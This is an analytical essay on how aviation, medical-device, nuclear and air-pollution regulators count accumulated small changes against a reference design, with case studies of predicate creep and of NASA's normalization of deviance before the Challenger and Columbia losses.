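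The committee therefore asked for generous relief. Its draft exempted safety improvements, changes needed to meet environmental rules, special-purpose derivatives such as firefighting aircraft, any project whose application arrived within five years of the rule taking effect, and any other change the FAA found acceptable. Products already over the threshold could grow by a further 10% in each measured dimension. The exemption for safety improvements makes sense, because without it an old aircraft could become too expensive to fix. The exemption for other acceptable changes is limited only by the FAA's judgement, which section 117 was meant to make more predictable.

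### One number or several

A fixed reference design is useful only if someone can decide when a changed design has moved too far from it. The working group had drafted several criteria, any one of which could make a change substantial, including a set percentage increase in thrust or weight. The committee accepted that a single number would be simple and consistent, but objected that it would not measure how much of the old evidence still applies. It also collected examples of aircraft that had grown a great deal without the FAA calling the change substantial.

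| Aircraft | Growth | Other changes the committee mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Piper J-3 Cub | Thrust up 188% under one certificate | None |
| Grumman AA-5A Cheetah | Horsepower up 73% | None to the airframe |
| Airbus single-aisle family | Weight and thrust up about 30% | A longer fuselage |
| Cessna 560XL | Weight and thrust up by as much as 87% | Fuselage length and wingspan up about 20% |

By the last version of the Cub's successor, the PA-18, which came under a second certificate, thrust had risen by more than 400%. The committee notes that the aircraft is still recognisably a Piper Cub. It concludes that a low threshold would be unfair to manufacturers, but that a high one, such as 200%, would let some aircraft avoid a new certificate even though most of their old evidence no longer applied.

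The examples prove less than the committee suggests. They show that a single threshold would have caught aircraft that the FAA let through, but not whether the FAA was right to do so, which is the question Congress had raised. The Cheetah is the most persuasive case, since putting a more powerful engine in an otherwise unchanged airframe leaves much of the old evidence intact. The working group had conceded part of the point in 2022. Some designers leave room for growth and can add thrust with little redesign, while others have to rebuild much of the aircraft, so the same percentage increase in thrust can require very different amounts of change.

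The committee's alternative uses five characteristics. A change, or an accumulation of changes, is substantial if it affects at least three of them.

| Characteristic | Aeroplanes | Rotorcraft |
|---|---|---|
| Main configuration or construction | For example, a low wing becomes a high wing, or a metal airframe becomes composite | For example, a different number of rotors, or a composite airframe |
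| Airframe (any one is enough) | Fuselage length changes by over 40%, its circumference or width by over 20%, wing or tail area by over 30%, or wing sweep by over 5 degrees | Fuselage length or circumference changes by over 20%, or rotor diameter or blade area grows by over 35% |
| Systems | Accumulated changes extensively affect the overall architecture or critical parts of the crew's controls and displays | Same |
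| Propulsion | The engine works on a different principle, such as a turbofan in place of a turboprop | Same |
| Thrust, power or maximum takeoff weight | Changes by over 45% | Changes by over 35% |

Moving an aircraft into another regulatory category, for example from small to large aeroplanes, would require a new certificate regardless of its score. The committee wanted to leave out small aeroplanes with nine or fewer passenger seats until it had studied the effects further.

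The committee tried the test on unnamed past projects. Two large aeroplanes had been given 43% more wing area, more than 55% more weight and new digital cockpits. They scored three, so their changes would have counted as substantial under the test, although the FAA had not treated them that way. The test is therefore stricter than past practice in some cases.

Another aircraft's score of only two is harder to accept. Compared with its original design, it had a fuselage 41% longer, 40% more wing area, 109% more thrust and 66% more weight. It also had a new cockpit, electronic engine controls and electronically controlled spoilers (panels on the wing that reduce lift). It scored only for airframe and for thrust and weight, because the committee regarded the changes to its systems as evolutionary. The description closely matches the 737 line up to the MAX. If that is the aircraft, the design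 that prompted the reform would not need a new certificate under the committee's test.

The scoring loses information in two ways. A 109% rise in thrust scores the same single point as a 46% rise, and an aeroplane could gain 39% in length, 29% in wing and tail area and 44% in thrust and weight without scoring any points. Many moderate changes can therefore count for nothing, which is also a problem with taking only the largest single difference. The committee would presumably answer that growth on that scale nearly always brings other changes with it. That is plausible for aircraft, though the entry that scored two suggests that the growth can take a long time to show up in the score.

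### The compromise of July 2026

In July 2025 the FAA asked for more detail. The *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026) sets out a compromise that would apply only if the FAA goes ahead with reference designs. One certificate could have several reference designs, since manufacturers often develop a family of aircraft along separate branches. To add one, the applicant would have to show that the whole product complies with the requirements at a single amendment level, meaning the rules as they stood after one particular revision. In 2024 the committee had wanted to let a new reference design keep some older requirements if it met the safety aims of the newer ones. The regulators would not agree to this, and the addendum drops it.

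In return, applicants get a fixed date. In one of the addendum's examples, a manufacturer applies in February 2023 to certify a model with a new engine, and the project then slips by two years. The changed and affected areas must meet requirements issued in the meantime, but the reference design can stay at the amendment level that applied in February 2023. The manufacturer therefore does not have to keep up with changing requirements across the whole aircraft.

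In another example, the FAA approves a model in 2023 with three exceptions concerning fire extinguishers and cargo compartments. The model cannot serve as a reference design until the manufacturer makes two further changes that bring those areas up to the level of the rest of the aircraft. Once it qualifies, the committee would have the FAA compare later changes with that configuration, rather than with the 1960s or 1980s original, when deciding whether they are substantial. The manufacturer could change a family of aircraft as much as it liked, provided it repeatedly showed along the way that an entire aircraft complied, a demanding requirement close to that for a new certificate.

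One weakness is that the ground rules in the addendum set no maximum age for the requirements a new reference design meets. The date of the original application for the changed model determines the amendment level, but the manufacturer may ask for reference status later. In the second example, the application dates from 2016, so the requirements were already at least seven years old when the design gained that status.

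### Whether lesser changes could avoid the comparison

The committee's 2024 draft of section 21.19 required a comparison with the reference design for every major change, before anyone decided whether the change was significant. The 2026 wording requires it only for changes already found to be significant. A manufacturer might therefore try to keep its changes below that level indefinitely.

For a quantity that adds up, this is difficult, because the test of significance must account for all previous relevant changes. Unrelated changes in between do not interrupt the count. The committee's 2024 report, for example, adds a 9% weight increase to a later 10% increase, despite an update to the cockpit displays between them. For rotorcraft, the 2026 addendum gives a rise of about 10% as an example of a significant change, and the committee's threshold for the weight criterion is 35%. Suppose that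 a manufacturer raises a helicopter's maximum takeoff weight by 7% six times, and that each significant change brings the affected areas up to the latest requirements, which restarts the count for significance.

| Increase | Weight over reference design | Rise counted for significance | Comparison with reference design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% | No |
| 2 | 14.5% | 14.5% | Yes |
| 3 | 22.5% | 7.0% | No |
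| 4 | 31.1% | 14.5% | Yes |
| 5 | 40.3% | 7.0% | No |
| 6 | 50.1% | 14.5% | Yes |

The fifth increase takes the helicopter past 35% without anyone making the comparison, but the sixth reveals it. Splitting the growth into small steps delays the comparison by one step and does not avoid it. (The helicopter would still need to meet two more criteria before the change became substantial.)

The process handles changes to systems less well, because they cannot be added up as percentages. The committee's systems criterion depends on accumulation across the aircraft, yet its rotorcraft examples generally class cockpit software updates as not significant if they do not change the crew's interface or require new ways of verifying compliance. If reviewers class twenty such updates one at a time and see no relation between them, the project never reaches the stage where anyone would assess their combined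 effect. Much depends on how reviewers interpret "relevant", which the addendum does not define.

The new definition of a significant change introduces an ambiguity by referring to previous changes "to the baseline product". That product already contains all the earlier changes, so an applicant who reads the definition literally could argue that there are none left to count. The committee plainly intends earlier changes to count. Its 2024 report specified where the count starts, and doing the same in the definition would make this misreading less likely.

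The addendum also contains two versions of section 21.19. One requires the comparison with the reference design. The other, proposed to replace the word "investigation" with "demonstration", keeps the present structure and does not mention a reference design. If the FAA adopted only the second version, the rule would not include a fixed point of comparison.

The committee and the regulators still disagree about whether newer safety requirements should count toward making a change significant. The regulators think a new requirement can show that the original assumptions no longer hold, even if the design has changed only moderately. Their example was new cockpit electronics on an aircraft certified before the current requirements for crew alerts. The committee replied that newer requirements had never decided a past case and that considering them would invite arbitrary rulings. It preferred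 to keep basing the test on the design, and to let the FAA impose a newer requirement directly where the older one is inadequate.

### Tracing effects across the aircraft

The addendum's proposals on affected areas respond more directly to the MCAS problem. An applicant would sort every component, function and characteristic into one of four groups: directly changed, indirectly affected, undetermined or unaffected. Anything still undetermined after investigation would count as affected. If a manufacturer fits a new wing, for example, the fuselage structure that holds it is clearly affected, but the rear fuselage may not be. The manufacturer could measure the strain there in flight and treat that part as unaffected if the readings matched those from the old aircraft.

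For requirements that concern the whole aircraft, applicants would have to search more widely for affected areas. They could not assess a new cockpit alert in isolation, because it might confuse or overload the crew when other alerts sound in an emergency. The committee's first version let applicants narrow the affected area on grounds of practicality, but the regulators rejected that. Under the 2026 version, applicants must find the full extent of the effects before asking for exceptions.

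### What the FAA has done

None of the committee's voting members opposed the addendum. Sixteen accepted it as written, six, including Boeing, accepted it with comments or exceptions, and one did not vote. Regulators had no vote, so this was agreement within the industry.

The committee can only advise the FAA. By July 2026, five and a half years after Congress passed section 117, the FAA had convened the international group, chartered the committee and sent the committee's first report back for more work. Section 21.19 still contained no reference design, and the addendum leaves open whether the FAA will adopt one. To adopt one, the FAA would have to propose a rule change, invite public comment and issue a final rule.

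Congress made a narrower demand in a 2024 law, which requires the FAA to propose a rule on public comment. Under the rule, the FAA would have to seek comment before excusing a manufacturer from a newer requirement as impractical, the ground on which the MAX received its exception on crew alerts. The committee drafted a procedure for this, but the draft would let the FAA skip the comment stage when it expects the public to have nothing new to add.

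## Counting rules for medical devices, nuclear plants and industrial emissions

Aviation regulators are still debating a fixed point of comparison, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses one for most medical devices. A manufacturer compares each altered device with the last version the FDA cleared. Some devices have still gradually become very different from anything doctors had tested on patients, mainly because the requirements for clearance can be so low. US nuclear regulators use a point of comparison that changes as the plant does. US air pollution rules add up increases and decreases in emissions, but only over a limited number of years.

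### Medical devices: comparing with the last cleared version

Most medical devices sold in the United States enter the market through a premarket notification, called a *510(k)* after a section of the law. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. The manufacturer must file a new 510(k) before selling an altered version if the alteration could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if there is a major change to the intended use.

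FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains how a manufacturer should apply this test. The manufacturer first considers why it is making the change. If it intends to significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, even for the better, it probably needs a new 510(k). Otherwise it works through flowcharts for changes to labelling, technology and materials, checking for new or altered risks. It also checks for unintended effects. For example, a new sterilisation method might weaken the material. It assesses simultaneous changes both separately and together. If it decides it doesn't need a new 510(k), it confirms the decision with routine tests and reconsiders if a result is unexpected. It then keeps a record of its reasoning and sells the altered device.

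For each change, the manufacturer compares the altered device with the most recently cleared version. If it makes a catheter wall 4% thinner three times, the third time it has to assess a wall that is 11.5% thinner than the cleared one. Only net change counts, so if the manufacturer restored the original wall, there would be no change to count.

The principle is at least as old as FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (1997), which referred to "the sum of the incremental changes". But in one passage, FDA told manufacturers to compare a changed device with the last cleared device "collectively with" the one on sale, which might already contain uncleared modifications. A manufacturer could have read this as permission to include those modifications in the baseline. The 2017 guidance has no such phrase and is more consistent.

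FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) uses the same comparison. A change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, or solely to return the software to its cleared specification, will probably not need a new 510(k). For other changes, the manufacturer considers three things:

- whether the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared version does not already control
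- whether it needs a new or modified safeguard to prevent such harm
- whether it could significantly affect the device's clinical performance

The FDA observes that traditional statistics cannot give the probability of a software failure, because such failures are systematic. If the manufacturer cannot estimate the overall probability of harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone. This makes one kind of drift harder, since the manufacturer can't wave through a series of updates on the ground that each adds only a little to the chance of a serious failure. (For AI devices, the FDA can also approve a plan of future changes in advance.)

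The threshold is the weaker part of the design, because the FDA concedes that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently, and the manufacturer is the first to decide whether a change qualifies. Unless FDA investigators ask to see the records, the agency learns about smaller changes only when the manufacturer next files a 510(k), and only if the original submission would have covered them. The FDA gives the example of resistors on a circuit board, which it would not expect a manufacturer to list. A manufacturer could replace every resistor over several years, and the FDA would rely on the manufacturer's quality system to detect any combined effect.

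### How device lineages still drift

When the trigger works, the manufacturer files a new 510(k), and the version the FDA clears becomes the new reference version. How much protection this gives depends on what the FDA examined. The manufacturer can compare its device with any suitable predicate, including a competitor's, and the FDA may have cleared that predicate because it resembled a still older device. Clearance can therefore reset the count without any clinical study of the altered device.

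According to FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?*, a manufacturer may be able to use a shorter procedure, the "Special 510(k)", for a change that affects neither the intended use nor the fundamental technology. The FDA can then clear the device based on summary information from the manufacturer's own design process. This is proportionate for a modest change, but it also lets the manufacturer reset the baseline for judging later changes with less work.

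The best-known example of a drifting lineage is a metal-on-metal hip, the DePuy ASR XL, which the FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the implant's predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 different hip sockets. By 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales had reported that about 13% of patients with the implant needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year.

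RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) reports that the clearance relied on "split predicates", meaning that three characteristics of the ASR XL each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them. Interacting software updates pose the same difficulty. The article also traces the chain back to three pre-1976 hip implants that manufacturers had long since discontinued because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other designs.

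A comparison with the oldest ancestors would therefore not have helped, because they were so poor that the ASR XL might have looked acceptable next to them. A fixed reference version is useful only if someone has shown that it is safe, and many old devices entered the 510(k) system simply because they were on sale when Congress created it in 1976. Congress had meant high-risk types such as metal-on-metal hips to go through a stricter process with clinical data, but at the end of 2012 the FDA still allowed 19 high-risk types to use the 510(k) route. Ardaugh and colleagues argued that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since the Australian registry showed a high rate of repeat surgery after nine months.

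Researchers call this kind of drift *predicate creep*, and it resembles bio-creep in drug trials. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes an odd case that began with a diagnostic kit for illegal drugs, which the FDA cleared in 1995. The kit served as the predicate for software that helped diagnose autoimmune disorders, cleared in 2005. That software then served as the predicate for a 2008 test that identifies where in the body a tumour originated. All three use a computer program to compare a sample with stored data, but two steps were enough to reach an entirely different medical purpose.

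Tracing such chains by hand is slow, and the FDA often publishes little technical detail. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, tried a shortcut using the FDA's product codes, which group devices by intended use and technology. They traced the da Vinci Si surgical robot through 50 devices with 15 different codes, including those for freezing equipment, an operating table and ordinary keyhole surgery instruments. A new code in a lineage shows where to look more closely, but it is a weak measure of risk because a device can change category harmlessly or become dangerous without changing category. The robot's ancestry also branches, so the number of codes reflects how many technologies its designers combined as well as how far any one of them drifted.

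### Heart implants and their supplements

Pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and other high-risk devices normally need *premarket approval*, for which the manufacturer submits clinical data. Once the FDA has approved a device, the manufacturer can change it through *supplements*, most of which do not require new clinical data.

*FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) counted every approval of these heart implants from 1979 to 2012, and found 77 original applications and 5,829 supplements. Original approvals had a median of 50 supplements each and stayed active for a median of 15 years. Many supplements dealt with manufacturing, but 37% changed the device's design. The paper also examined 64 supplements from 2010 to 2012 in a category that often involves significant design changes. Only 15 (23%) included new clinical data.

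These figures show how much can change after approval, but not whether the changes did harm. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, looked for a link to recalls in 373 devices of all kinds that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2019. Those devices had 10,776 supplements by the end of 2021. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of the most serious class of recall. Only 1.2% of the supplements were in the one category that requires clinical data. Of the 1,635 supplements that changed a device's design or components, 61% went through a procedure meant for minor design changes.

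Dubin and colleagues also describe two defibrillator leads (the wires that connect the device to the heart), the Sprint Fidelis and the Riata. The FDA had approved both as supplements to devices from the mid-1990s. Hundreds of thousands of patients received the leads before their recalls in 2007 and 2011, and the leads were linked to several deaths. Each original approval had 80 or more supplements by 2012, though some may have come after the recalls.

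The connection between supplements and recalls has other possible explanations. Doctors may use some devices more, which could lead to more modifications and also expose more faults. A troublesome device may also need more supplements because its manufacturer keeps trying to fix it. Among recalled devices, the median time from approval to first recall was 1.9 years, which is evidence against drift over many years as the main cause. At the median rate of 2.5 supplements a year, a device would have had about five by then, probably mostly for manufacturing processes. Many recalls may therefore result from faults in the original design or in a single change.

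Better records could help separate these explanations. In 2010 the FDA approved a design change to a part of the HeartMate II heart pump called the bend relief. In 2012 the pump was recalled, in the most serious recall class, because bend reliefs were becoming disconnected. Dubin and colleagues found nothing in the FDA's database to link the two events. Without such links, a regulator can count the changes to a device but can't easily learn which ones mattered.

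### Nuclear plants: a tenth of the remaining margin

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases a plant's licence partly on a *final safety analysis report*, which describes the plant and analyses how it would behave in an accident. The operator updates the report as the plant changes. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the text of section 50.59, allows the operator to alter the plant without the NRC's approval unless the change meets any of eight criteria or requires amending the licence's technical specifications.

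Four of the criteria concern the amount of added risk. The operator needs approval if a change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of a malfunction, or the consequences of either. The other four concern the kind of change. They cover changes that would introduce a new type of accident, give a malfunction a new result, exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, or depart from the report's methods of calculation. The last criterion stops an operator from offsetting a real increase in risk by switching to a more favourable formula.

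Before 1999, an operator needed approval if a change might increase the probability or consequences of an accident at all. The Federal Register (1999) gives the NRC's reasons for relaxing this rule. Strict interpretation had burdened the industry without clear safety benefits, and the NRC considered its dose limits conservative enough that minimal increases would not affect safety. The old threshold of zero had the advantage that even small increases were not supposed to accumulate without review.

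For the consequences of an accident, the NRC gave "minimal" a number. Let d be the radiation dose that the operator currently calculates for a particular accident, and L the regulatory limit. An increase is minimal if it is no larger than

0.1 × (L − d)

The allowed increase therefore shrinks as the dose approaches the limit. The NRC preferred this to letting operators raise the dose to the limit without approval, because it wanted to be able to check an operator's analysis before the change went ahead.

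The operator recalculates the margin for each change. The NRC stated in 1999 that operators should judge changes against the existing plant, not the plant as first licensed, and section 50.59 treats the safety report as already including the results of earlier evaluations. The industry's guidance, NEI 96-07, takes the same approach. The NRC endorsed a revised edition from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, in 2000. A worked example in a later draft appendix (NEI, 2011) starts from a previously calculated dose of 4 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and a limit of 25 rem. An increase of 1.4 rem is minimal because it is less than a tenth of the difference, which is 2.1 rem.

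Each change of the maximum size leaves 90% of the remaining margin, so n such changes leave 0.9ⁿ of the original margin. The table shows this for a thyroid dose that starts at 25 rem, with a limit of 300 rem.

| Changes of the maximum size | Calculated dose (rem) | Original margin left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 52.5 | 90% |
| 5 | 137.6 | 59% |
| 10 | 204.1 | 35% |
| 20 | 266.6 | 12% |

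After twenty changes, the calculated dose is more than ten times its starting level, and none of the changes has needed the NRC's approval under this criterion. If the operator had to measure the total increase from the original 25 rem and compare it with a tenth of the original margin, the second change would need approval.

This is the worst case, and for some accidents the rule prevents it. The NRC's Standard Review Plan, a manual for its own reviewers, sets lower guideline values for certain accidents, and an operator may not exceed them without approval. For a fuel-handling accident, the value is 75 rem. An operator starting from 25 rem could take one full step to 52.5 and a shorter one to 75, but would need approval to go any higher. Even without a guideline value, the dose can never exceed the limit, which is a stronger guarantee than a percentage trigger with no ceiling. One plant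 is also unlikely to need twenty changes that each raise the dose from the same accident by the maximum. If it did, the NRC would have some chance of noticing, because operators must keep a written evaluation of every such change and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

A moving baseline can also be too strict. Some operators pointed out that they might improve a plant and later lose the benefit. Suppose an operator cuts a calculated dose from 60 rem to 20, and a later change brings it back to 60. The increase of 40 rem exceeds 28 rem, a tenth of the margin, so the operator needs approval to return to the original dose. A comparison with the older version of the plant would show no net change.

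The criteria for frequency and likelihood rely more on judgement. The NRC accepted guidance under which an operator need not count a change in probability if it is too small or uncertain to show that the probability has changed. That is sensible for any one change, but, as with Luce's cups of coffee, many indiscernible increases can add up to a discernible one.

### Tracking total plant risk

The NRC has another method that handles this better. *Regulatory Guide 1.174* covers changes to a plant's licensing basis that operators submit for approval. It uses a *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model that combines the chances of many failures to estimate how often serious accidents would happen. The two main results are the yearly frequencies of damage to the reactor core and of a large, early release of radioactive material.

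Under the guide, an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per year counts as very small. The NRC will normally consider an increase of between one in a million and one in 100,000 only if the plant's total frequency is below about one in 10,000. It also expects operators to track the cumulative effect of earlier changes. Twenty changes that each add 0.9 in a million would all count as very small, but together they would add 18 in a million, more than the NRC would normally accept for a single change. Because the assessment models the whole plant, it can also reveal interactions between changes if the model represents them.

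In 1999 some commenters wanted the NRC to use the guide's figures to define "minimal" in section 50.59. The NRC refused because it had written the guide for changes that its staff would review, and because the guide covers severe accidents that are outside the scope of section 50.59. As a result, the more careful accounting applied to changes that the NRC would review anyway.

The NRC has since proposed letting operators use quantitative risk results to show that an increase in frequency or likelihood is minimal. The proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, followed a presidential order of May 2025. The operator would need a risk model that the NRC had already accepted for another purpose, and would have to preserve safety margins and backup protections. The relevant figures would include the plant's total core damage frequency as well as the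 increase from the change. The total would show accumulated risk, which a series of separate judgements does not. But the method would be optional, so an operator could still use engineering judgement for a change that looked worse in the model.

The proposal would also loosen the rule on calculation methods, letting an operator with an approved programme for checking its models change some methods without asking the NRC. This would help operators of new reactor designs, who will learn a great deal from early operation. It could also make accumulated change harder to track, because doses calculated by the old and new methods are not directly comparable. Recalculating the reference version by the new method would solve that problem. Section 50.59 contained neither proposed change as of 9 July 2026.

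### Industrial emissions: adding up within a time window

Under New Source Review, a US Clean Air Act programme, the owner of a large industrial plant needs a permit before making a *major modification*. The permit usually requires modern pollution controls, which can be expensive, so owners have a strong reason to keep their changes below the threshold.

Under the main federal rules, a project is a major modification only if it fails two tests. For the first test, the owner estimates the increase in emissions from the project itself. For nitrogen oxides, an increase of 40 tons a year is significant. The baseline is the plant's average emissions over 24 consecutive months, which most industries can choose from the previous ten years. An owner can therefore make the increase look smaller by choosing a busy period.

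If the project's increase is significant, the owner calculates the *net* increase for the whole plant by adding other increases and subtracting decreases. The period for these changes starts five years before construction begins and ends when the new emissions start. Decreases count only if they are enforceable. The owner leaves out any change that the authorities already relied on when issuing an earlier permit of this kind, so a permit resets the count.

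Adding up emissions over five years does little to prevent gradual growth, because only the second test uses that total, and a project must be large enough by itself to reach it. Suppose a plant carries out one unrelated project a year, and each adds 35 tons of nitrogen oxides. No project reaches the 40 tons that would trigger the second test, so emissions can rise by 210 tons in six years without the total being checked. In practice, the second test often helps the owner. A project that adds 100 tons can escape review if the owner cut emissions by 80 tons by shutting down a boiler three years earlier. This rewards real reductions in the plant's total pollution.

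The defence against splitting is *project aggregation*, treating nominally separate projects as one. In 2018 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed that it combines projects that are "substantially related", technically or economically, and presumes that projects three or more years apart are unrelated in this sense. The EPA's approach resembles the FAA's power to reclassify an undeclared series of aircraft changes, but it has a time limit that an owner can plan around.

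Evidence of splitting tends to come from company documents. In a 1993 memorandum about a 3M plant in Minnesota, the EPA listed signs that an owner might be avoiding review, including several applications for minor permits within a short time, funding requests that covered the projects together, and forecasts of demand that only the combined projects could meet. Such documents can expose a deliberate plan in a particular case, but they do not show how common splitting is, and they would not reveal a plant that grew through projects nobody had planned together.

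The Clean Air Act counts emissions increases more strictly in areas with serious or severe ozone pollution. An increase in the organic compounds that help form ozone is exempt from review as too small only if the plant's net increases over five consecutive calendar years, including the new one, total no more than 25 tons. This count applies even if the new project's increase is not significant by itself. A plant that added 6 tons a year would exceed the limit in the fifth year, but one that added 5 tons a year never would, because its five-year total would never exceed 25 tons. After twenty years, that plant's emissions would have risen by 100 tons.

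## Normalization of deviance: when the standard moves with the system

A trigger can also fail when engineers measure accumulated change correctly, because the people who judge the measurements can gradually accept more change. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this *normalization of deviance*, in which a group comes to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of why NASA kept flying its space shuttles with a known fault. In January 1986 that fault destroyed the Challenger and killed its crew of seven.

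In Vaughan's account, NASA repeated a five-step cycle. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. They compared the next sign with what they had accepted the last time, not with the original design, so the standard itself moved through predecessor comparisons.

Each decision made sense to the people making it. *System Effects*, a later chapter by Vaughan, describes three ways in which warnings lost their force. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by flights with little or none. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Others became routine, and engineers took the repetition as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Vaughan adds that the cycle kept going because deadlines and budgets left no time for a thorough study of problems that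 the shuttle seemed to tolerate, and because senior managers depended on the project's own engineers for their information.

### The O-rings, flight by flight

The contractor Morton Thiokol built each shuttle's two solid rocket boosters from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each *field joint* between segments, and two more sealed the joint at the nozzle. Putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

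An appendix to the Presidential Commission's report records the damage after each flight and how NASA treated it in launch reviews. The table lists the flights on which a primary ring eroded and the greatest depth of erosion in inches.

| Flight | Field joint | Nozzle joint | Treatment in later launch reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 | None | Not discussed before the next flight |
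| 41-B, February 1984 | 0.040 | 0.039 | "Acceptable" |
| 41-C, April 1984 | None | 0.034 | Not mentioned at the top-level review |
| 41-D, August 1984 | 0.028 | 0.046 | "Allowable" |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 0.038 | None | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-D, April 1985 | None | 0.068 | No mention found |
| 51-B, April 1985 | None | 0.171 | "Closed" after a change to the leak test |
| 51-G, June 1985 | None | 0.023 | No mention found |
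| 51-I, August 1985 | None | 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A, October 1985 | None | 0.075 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | None | 0.039 | "No 61-B flight anomalies" at the top level |
| 61-C, January 1986 | 0.004 | 0.011 | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

NASA's description of the joint damage changed much more clearly than the damage itself, which did not get steadily deeper. The deepest field-joint erosion before a field joint failed on Challenger had come on the second shuttle flight.

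Damage became more frequent, probably because of a change NASA made for safety. Before each launch, technicians blew air into the joints to check for leaks. At low pressure the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, so NASA raised the pressure. The stronger blast left holes in the putty that could later let jets of hot gas reach the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had field-joint damage, but after NASA raised the pressure there to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of flights did. At the nozzle, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as NASA raised the pressure in two steps. Managers at both organisations knew about the side effect.

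In March 1984 the engineers quantified acceptable erosion. They calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. A year later, flight 51-B returned with 0.171 inches eroded from a primary ring and 0.032 inches from its backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, explained that the calculation had assumed the primary ring would seal, and this ring had never sealed.

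Mulloy then imposed a *launch constraint*, which required NASA, before each launch, to resolve the problem or justify flying without a fix. He waived it for six consecutive flights before Challenger's. On 23 January 1986, five days before the accident, someone marked the problem as closed in the tracking system. Mulloy later called the closure an error.

NASA made the official standard stricter on one point in December 1982, when it stopped classifying the field joint's backup ring as a reliable second seal. Tests had shown that the joint could open under pressure and leave that ring loose. Yet in February 1985, Thiokol and NASA managers were still citing the backup ring as a reason to accept damage to the primary ring.

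### Foam strikes and the loss of Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's wing. Columbia broke apart on its return, killing all seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) described a history similar to that of the O-rings. NASA's original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and NASA had to replace more than 300 of them.

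The foam that hit Columbia came from a ramp near one of the struts that held the shuttle to the tank. The board found that this ramp had lost foam on six earlier flights, and that NASA had missed two of those losses. After the first loss, in 1983, NASA closed the matter because technicians had repaired the tiles, although nobody had corrected the cause. After a loss in 1992, one office called the damage an accepted risk, while another said foam loss was not a safety issue.

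In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off the space shuttle's external tank and damaged a booster. NASA had classified the earlier losses it knew about as in-flight anomalies, which someone had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time managers only asked for a study, and they let its deadline slip until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's last.

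The case for flying relied on past success. A briefing noted that foam had not dangerously damaged a shuttle in 112 flights, including three on which the ramp was known to have shed foam. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% chance that the ramp would not shed foam. The board later found that it had done so on seven of the 72 flights with usable images, or about 10%.

The board also found that NASA had a process for re-evaluating a hazard when it changed a design or replaced a component, but no process for doing so after an anomaly. Foam could therefore keep breaking off without anyone having to reopen the original analysis.

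The Columbia accident supports Vaughan's theory less strongly than it appears to. Vaughan worked on the board's staff and, according to the NASA history volume *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. The foam records are evidence for the theory, but the board did not test it independently.

### A moving system and a moving standard

People often use "drift" both for a system moving past a fixed standard and for the standard itself moving. A fixed numerical trigger protects against the first but not the second, because the people who apply the number can change it, waive it or decide that an event does not count.

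In the earlier example of 3% updates, the fourth update brings the risk to 12.6% above the reference version, past the 10% limit. Suppose a committee sees that nothing bad has happened and raises the limit to 15%. The fifth update brings the increase to 15.9%, so the committee raises the limit to 20%, and later to 25% and 35%. After ten updates the risk has risen by 34% without a reassessment, even though the reference version stayed fixed and every measurement was correct.

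When a fixed limit would have triggered a reassessment of the O-rings depends on when the limit was set. A limit of zero, the original expectation, would have triggered one after the second flight. A limit of 0.095 inches, the depth that engineers had tested, would have done so only after flight 51-B, and no field joint would ever have reached it. If an organisation adopts a fixed limit after it has begun to accept damage, the limit preserves the lowered standard.

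NASA's phrase "within experience base" is a standard that moves by itself. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the depths of damage on successive flights, flight n passes when

xₙ ≤ max(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If the damage exceeds the previous maximum and the shuttle still returns safely, the new depth becomes the maximum. Once an O-ring had lost 0.171 inches without disaster, a loss of 0.075 inches looked unremarkable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the experience base to an "elastic waistband".

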